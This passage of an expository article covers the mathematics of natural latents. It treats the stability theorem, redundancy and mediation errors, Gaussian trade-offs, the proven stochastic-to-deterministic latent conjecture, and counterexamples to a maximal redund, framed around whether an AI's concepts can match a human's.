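And I(X;Λ′|Y,Λ) is at most H(Λ′|Y), because X can't remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than remains once Y is known. Adding up the pieces proves the theorem.

So if the human's Λ′ is a deterministic natural latent and the AI's Λ explains the correlation, then Λ nearly determines Λ′, whatever else Λ contains. Natural latents are also the only latents that give the human this guarantee. The AI might use either X or Y as its latent, since each makes the views independent. Λ′ must therefore be a function of X and also a function of Y to be a function of the AI's latent in both cases.

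Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Let Λ′ be the side that comes up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines Λ′ exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. The batches are independent given the bias Λ, so Λ mediates exactly. Wentworth and Lorell's general bound, which counts the larger redundancy error twice, limits the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ to about 0.12 bits. The inequality above lowers that limit to 0.058 bits, and the actual value is about 0.041 bits.

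By the theorem, when all the errors are zero, every redund is a function of every mediator. Any latent that fully explains the correlation must therefore contain the whole common part. The inequality K ≤ C compares only two numbers and does not imply this relationship between the variables. The theorem also implies that two exact deterministic natural latents determine each other, so they are the same variable up to relabeling. In the approximate case, each leaves only a little uncertainty about the other.

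The stochastic version of the theorem guarantees only that Λ contains nearly all the information Λ′ carries about the views, since Λ′ may also contain noise that no other latent could predict. It also requires Λ and Λ′ to be independent given the views. Without this independence, the guarantee can fail. Let X and Y be independent fair bits, let Λ be a separate coin toss, and let Λ′ record whether Λ matches X. On its own, Λ′ carries no information about either view, so it passes the stochastic redundancy test, and Λ trivially mediates. But once Λ is known, Λ′ reveals X. The March 2025 paper avoids this problem by redrawing the human's latent from its distribution given the views, using fresh randomness.

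Both versions assume that the agents divide the world into the same views and assign the same probability to every pair of values. The agreement on probabilities has to be very close. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample with two views, X and Y, of a million bits each. The first agent is almost certain that Y is a copy of X, and the second is almost certain that X and Y are independent, but each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The relative entropy between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Yet the first agent has a natural latent containing a million bits, X itself, while a constant, which contains no information, is a natural latent for the second. The errors are about a billionth of a bit in both cases.

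Wentworth and Lorell consider the reply that these agents really do hold opposite theories, and that relative entropy is a poor measure of how similar they are. But a human and an AI will rarely agree on every probability, so a practical guarantee would still need a measure of near-agreement under which it holds.

### More than two views

With three or more views, mediation requires all of them to be independent given Λ. Redundancy then has two definitions. In the September 2025 paper, each view alone must determine Λ, while in the March version, removing any one view must lose no information about Λ.

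The two meanings give different results for the three observers who each see a different pair of three coins. Their K is 0, so only a constant can be recovered from every view separately. But any two observers together see all three coins, so the full triple can be recovered from all but one view. The views are also independent given the triple, so under the weaker definition it is an exact natural latent with 3 bits. According to the 2026 post, the weaker definition doesn't help for jointly Gaussian views without perfect correlations, because a latent that is exactly recoverable from all but one view then gives no information about any of the views.

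A single roll of a die reveals very little about its bias, but any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give almost the same estimate as the full set. If each roll is a view, the bias can therefore pass at most the weaker test. Wentworth and Lorell's error bound for that test grows with the number of views, so they recommend grouping the rolls into two runs of 500. With only two views, leaving one out leaves a single view, so the weaker and stronger tests are the same.

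### The objection that exact natural latents almost never exist

If all pairs of values are possible, an exact natural latent can exist only when the views are independent. Even slight noise in every observation usually makes all pairs possible. A joint distribution chosen at random has probability zero of being block-shaped. The exact theorem therefore applies to almost nothing that a human or an AI would observe.

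Wentworth and Lorell accept this but reply that the interesting cases are usually approximate. Their physical example is a gas at equilibrium, where any sizeable chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

The example of the factory's dice supports the reply. K is exactly zero because either type of die can produce any sequence of rolls. But the type of die is almost perfectly shared and explains all of the correlation, so K misses a variable that two observers could use with confidence.

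The result is less encouraging for the noisy bits, because the hidden bit mediates exactly but each view leaves 0.298 bits of uncertainty about it. If the human's concept is the hidden bit, the stability theorem guarantees only that an AI's exact mediator will leave at most 0.596 bits of the 1-bit concept undetermined. An AI that uses X as its latent leaves 0.298 bits undetermined.

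## Approximate natural latents, 2025 to 2026: how small the errors can be

For the noisy bits, the hidden bit and a copy of X both explain the whole correlation, but the redundancy errors add up to 0.342 bits for the hidden bit and 0.469 bits for the copy. A constant has no redundancy error but leaves all 0.531 bits of the correlation unexplained. These numbers are related because the three errors of any latent satisfy a single identity.

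### An identity that links the errors

For any two views and any latent,

I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ).

The proof needs only the chain rule. The first redundancy error is what the pair tells about Λ minus what Y alone tells: I(Λ;X|Y) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(Λ;Y). For the second, expand I(X,Λ;Y) in two orders:

I(X;Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) = I(Λ;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ).

When we solve this for I(Λ;Y|X) and add the two errors, the terms in I(Λ;Y) cancel, which leaves the identity. The formula in the section on Wyner is the special case with no mediation error.

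A 2026 series of posts on Gaussian natural latents, which opens with *two classical answers to what do two variables share*, uses the gaps between K, I and C as lower bounds on the errors. If both redundancy errors are zero, Λ carries at most K bits about the views, so the mediation error is at least I − K, which is the full 0.531 bits for the noisy bits. If the mediation error is zero, Λ carries at least C bits, so the redundancy errors must add up to at least C − I, which is 0.342 bits in the same example. Using the hidden bit as Λ achieves this second lower bound.

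### The Gaussian trade-off

Gaussian views allow us to trace the whole curve between these two ends. Take Wyner's construction, but let the private noise be correlated as well:

X = √t Λ + √(1−t) N₁ and Y = √t Λ + √(1−t) N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ have correlation s. This is the correlation the views keep once we know Λ, so the mediation error is −½ log₂(1 − s²). The views' overall correlation is t + (1 − t)s. Setting it equal to ρ gives t = (ρ − s)/(1 − s). At s = 0 we have Wyner's latent, and at s = ρ the latent tells us nothing.

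The information Λ carries about the pair comes to ½ log₂[(1+ρ)(1−s)/((1−ρ)(1+s))]. When we put this into the identity, most of the factors cancel. By symmetry each view accounts for half of the total, so the redundancy error per view is

½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + s)).

No latent has a smaller total redundancy error for the same mediation error. By the identity, minimizing the total redundancy error at a given mediation error means minimizing the information the latent carries about the views. This is Wyner's problem with a limit on the leftover dependence in place of exact independence. Sula and Gastpar (2022) solved it in full in *The Gray-Wyner Network and Wyner's Common Information for Gaussian Sources*.

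At ρ = 0.9, where the views share 1.198 bits, the curve passes through these points:

| Correlation left, s | Mediation error | Redundancy error per view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.463 |
| 0.3 | 0.068 | 0.274 |
| 0.474 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 0.7 | 0.486 | 0.080 |
| 0.9 | 1.198 | 0 |

At the top of the table, leaving 6% of the mutual information unexplained cuts the redundancy error by 41%. The middle row makes the largest of the errors as small as possible, and for any ρ this minimum occurs at s = ρ/(1 + ρ).

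The redundancy error of an exact mediator and the balanced error are both largest when the two views are almost, but not quite, identical. As ρ approaches 1, the redundancy error rises to half a bit per view, and the balanced error rises to ½ log₂(4/3), about 0.21 bits. When ρ is exactly 1, both drop to zero because Λ can be X.

The error can be small relative to the information the views share. At ρ = 0.999, the views share about 4.5 bits, and a balanced error of 0.21 bits is less than 5% of that. Coins and dice behave similarly. If every bias is equally likely, two runs of 1,000 flips of the same coin share about 3.9 bits, and two runs of a million share about 8.9. The redundancy error of the bias is half a bit in both cases, which is 13% of the shared information for the shorter runs and 6% for the longer ones.

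A small error in bits means little unless we also know how many bits the views share. Weakly correlated views share few. At ρ = 0.5 the mutual information is itself 0.21 bits, so a constant meets any error threshold that the best latent for nearly identical views can meet. For any Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.5 or less, no latent has a smaller sum of all three errors than a constant.

The relative error also does not shrink if the shared information comes from many weakly linked features. Csirmaz's result on pooled draws implies that the least total error for a thousand independent copies of a pair is exactly a thousand times the least total error for one copy.

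When features differ in strength, the best latent adds redundancy error where each bit explains the most correlation. Near a leftover correlation s, each extra bit of redundancy error per view explains 2s/(1 − s) bits of correlation, which is 18 bits at s = 0.9 but only half a bit at s = 0.2. The optimal latent therefore brings every strongly correlated feature down to the same leftover correlation and ignores any feature that starts below it. The Gaussian posts predict that as observers move apart and their views become less correlated, their shared concepts will lose features one at a time instead of gradually blurring. This prediction comes from Gaussian models and has not yet been observed in real minds or neural networks.

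### From random latents to functions

These lower bounds apply to stochastic latents. Deterministic latents are more restrictive but easier to use, because the stability theorem needs no independence assumption for them. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors larger by at most a small factor.

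That August they published a proof of their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They first redrew the latent from its distribution given one view alone, which made one redundancy error exactly zero. They then improved the redrawn latent until no error could fall without another rising. Finally, they merged values of the latent that led to the same predictions, and the result was a function of a single view. They believed the errors grew by a factor of at most nine.

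Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they worked through this proof for about 20 hours before they found its fatal flaw, a step that could multiply the error without limit.

Redrawing the latent can do that. Suppose Alice's X is 1 in one round out of a million, and in those rounds Bob's Y is a fair coin toss. In all other rounds both are 0. The latent Λ = Y has a total error of one millionth of a bit, because Alice can't predict the toss. If we redraw Λ given X, it becomes a fresh toss that Bob can't see, and its redundancy error is 5.3 millionths of a bit. If X is 1 only once in a trillion rounds, redrawing multiplies the error by about 10, and the factor keeps rising as the event gets rarer.

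Wentworth and Lorell's stability theorem still held, because its proof doesn't use the broken step, but their argument that the deterministic conditions exclude nothing important no longer worked.

Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true, and they looked for counterexamples by computer. For two fair bits that sometimes differ, the best deterministic latent was either a copy of one bit or a constant, whichever had the smaller error. The best random latent usually took the bits' shared value when they matched and was a fair coin toss when they differed. In the running example, such a latent has a total error of about 0.27 bits, against 0.469 for a copy of X. The ratio of the deterministic total to the random one peaks at about 1.82, when the bits differ roughly 11% of the time and the copy and the constant are equally good. Searches over views with three values each found ratios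 of around 1.79.

They hoped to turn this pattern into a proof. A copy or a constant always achieves a total error equal to the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X), so it would be enough to show that no stochastic latent gets below some fixed fraction of that number. A reader pointed out that no such bound holds in general. Suppose Alice and Bob have k coin tosses in common and k private ones each. All three quantities equal k, but the common tosses are a natural latent with zero error.

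Harwood and Gillen guessed in January 2026 that an automated theorem prover might settle the matter in a year or two. It took seven months. In August 2026 Lorell published a proof written with the help of language models in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. For any two views with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of the pair such that

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ M · [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)]

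for every latent Λ, with M = 1771. Another researcher had already written out the conjecture in Lean by hand, and Lorell's proof, with a little adaptation, establishes that version as well.

Contributors have since lowered M to 698 and then to 96. M can't be less than 1.948, and Lorell expects the true value to lie between about 2 and 5. A separate Lean proof, produced mainly with GPT-5.6, extends the theorem to any number of views, with a constant that depends on how many views there are. The proof covers both definitions of redundancy for three or more views.

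### What the theorem means for K

An exact natural latent exists only when K = I = C, and the new theorem gives an approximate counterpart. Because Γ is a function of the pair, I(X,Y;Γ) is just H(Γ), and the identity becomes

H(Γ) = I(X;Y) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) − I(X;Y|Γ).

So the entropy of Γ differs from the mutual information I by no more than the total error. A pair with a very good stochastic latent also has an approximate common part with nearly I bits of entropy, even when stray noise has reduced the Gács–Körner common information K to zero.

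With M = 96, however, this guarantee often adds nothing. In the running example, it guarantees a function with a total error of at most 26 bits, but a copy of X already achieves 0.469 bits. The theorem is useful only if a stochastic latent's total error is below 1/96 of what a copy or a constant achieves. This never happens for two fair noisy bits, where the error of the better of those two is at most 1.82 times that of a stochastic latent. It can happen with large views, such as two images that share thousands of bits and each have thousands more of their own. If some latent for these images has a total error of one bit, the theorem guarantees a function with a total error of at most 96 bits.

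A more demanding version would require Γ to explain at least as much of the correlation as Λ does, and compare only the redundancy errors. It is false for every constant factor. For the noisy bits, let Λ equal X with probability 1/1000 and be blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.1% below the full 0.531 bits, and its redundancy error is only 0.00047 bits. A constant Γ fails the requirement because its mediation error is the full 0.531 bits. Any other function of the two bits must change value at least twice as we go around the four possible pairs, changing one bit at a time. Each change in value adds at least 0.234 bits of redundancy error, for a total of at least 0.469, a thousand times the error of Λ. Making Λ blank more often makes this ratio as large as we like.

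The difference arises because a random latent, unlike a single function, can switch between two functions by tossing a coin. The theorem about sums avoids this problem because Γ can be the constant, whose total error is almost as small as Λ's.

### The maximal redund

The common part has another property that we might hope to keep in the approximate case. It contains everything that any exact redund reveals about the views. In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell's *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* asked for an approximate version, called a *maximal redund*. Given an error allowance ε, it is a variable Ω that meets three conditions, each to within a small multiple of ε:

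- Ω is itself a redund.
- The two views together nearly determine Ω.
- Once we know Ω, any redund Γ with errors of at most ε tells us almost nothing more about the views, so I(X,Y;Γ|Ω) is small.

They suggested that multiples of 2 or 3 would be good enough. A proof would also have settled the April conjecture.

One commenter called the problem "a pretty straightforward generalization of Gacs-Korner common information" and then proposed a counterexample made of many independent noisy copies. For example, Alice could have 1,000 fair bits, and Bob could have the same bits with each one flipped independently with probability 0.01. The commenter gave the mutual information per bit as p log₂ p + (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is negative. The correct value is 1 bit higher, or 0.919 bits here, which leaves Bob with 0.081 bits of uncertainty about each of Alice's bits.

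Each of Alice's bits is therefore a redund with an error of 0.081 bits, so Ω must contain nearly all the information in each one. Alice's whole sequence meets this requirement, but its redundancy error is 81 bits. The commenter thought it obvious that no better choice of Ω could avoid this growth, but did not prove it.

Csirmaz's reduction turns Ω, which covers n draws, into a single-draw variable whose redundancy errors are at most 1/n as large. If Ω's redundancy errors stay below a fixed limit as n grows, the single-draw variable's errors shrink to zero, so it must leave nearly all 0.919 bits of correlation unexplained. But if Ω also determines each of Alice's bits to within 3ε, or 0.24 bits, the single-draw variable can leave at most 0.24 bits unexplained. So Ω can't meet both conditions when n is large. For multiples of ε larger than 3, a lower flip probability produces the same contradiction.

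In a 2026 preprint, Grisha Pochuev reaches the same conclusion with a simpler pair. Alice sees a random string of n bits, and Bob sees the same string, except that with probability ε he sees only a blank. Each bit of the string is a redund with error ε. If Ω is a copy of Alice's string, its redundancy error is nε, because Bob misses all n bits with probability ε. If Ω is a copy of Bob's view, Alice can't tell whether it is blank. When ε is one in a million, that uncertainty is 21 times ε, and the factor grows as ε shrinks. Pochuev proves that no compromise between the two keeps every error within fixed multiples of ε.

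So the conjecture fails in the form Wentworth and Lorell wanted. Once small errors are allowed, there can be many acceptable shared variables that can't be combined into a single acceptable one. This doesn't affect the theorem on deterministic natural latents, which compares their errors only with those of other latents for the same views.

Both counterexamples combine many small errors but keep the allowance fixed. The commenter suggested a looser standard that judges a redund by the fraction of its entropy that is shared. By that measure, Alice's 1,000 bits together are no worse than any one of them, because Bob can account for about 92% of the information in either case.
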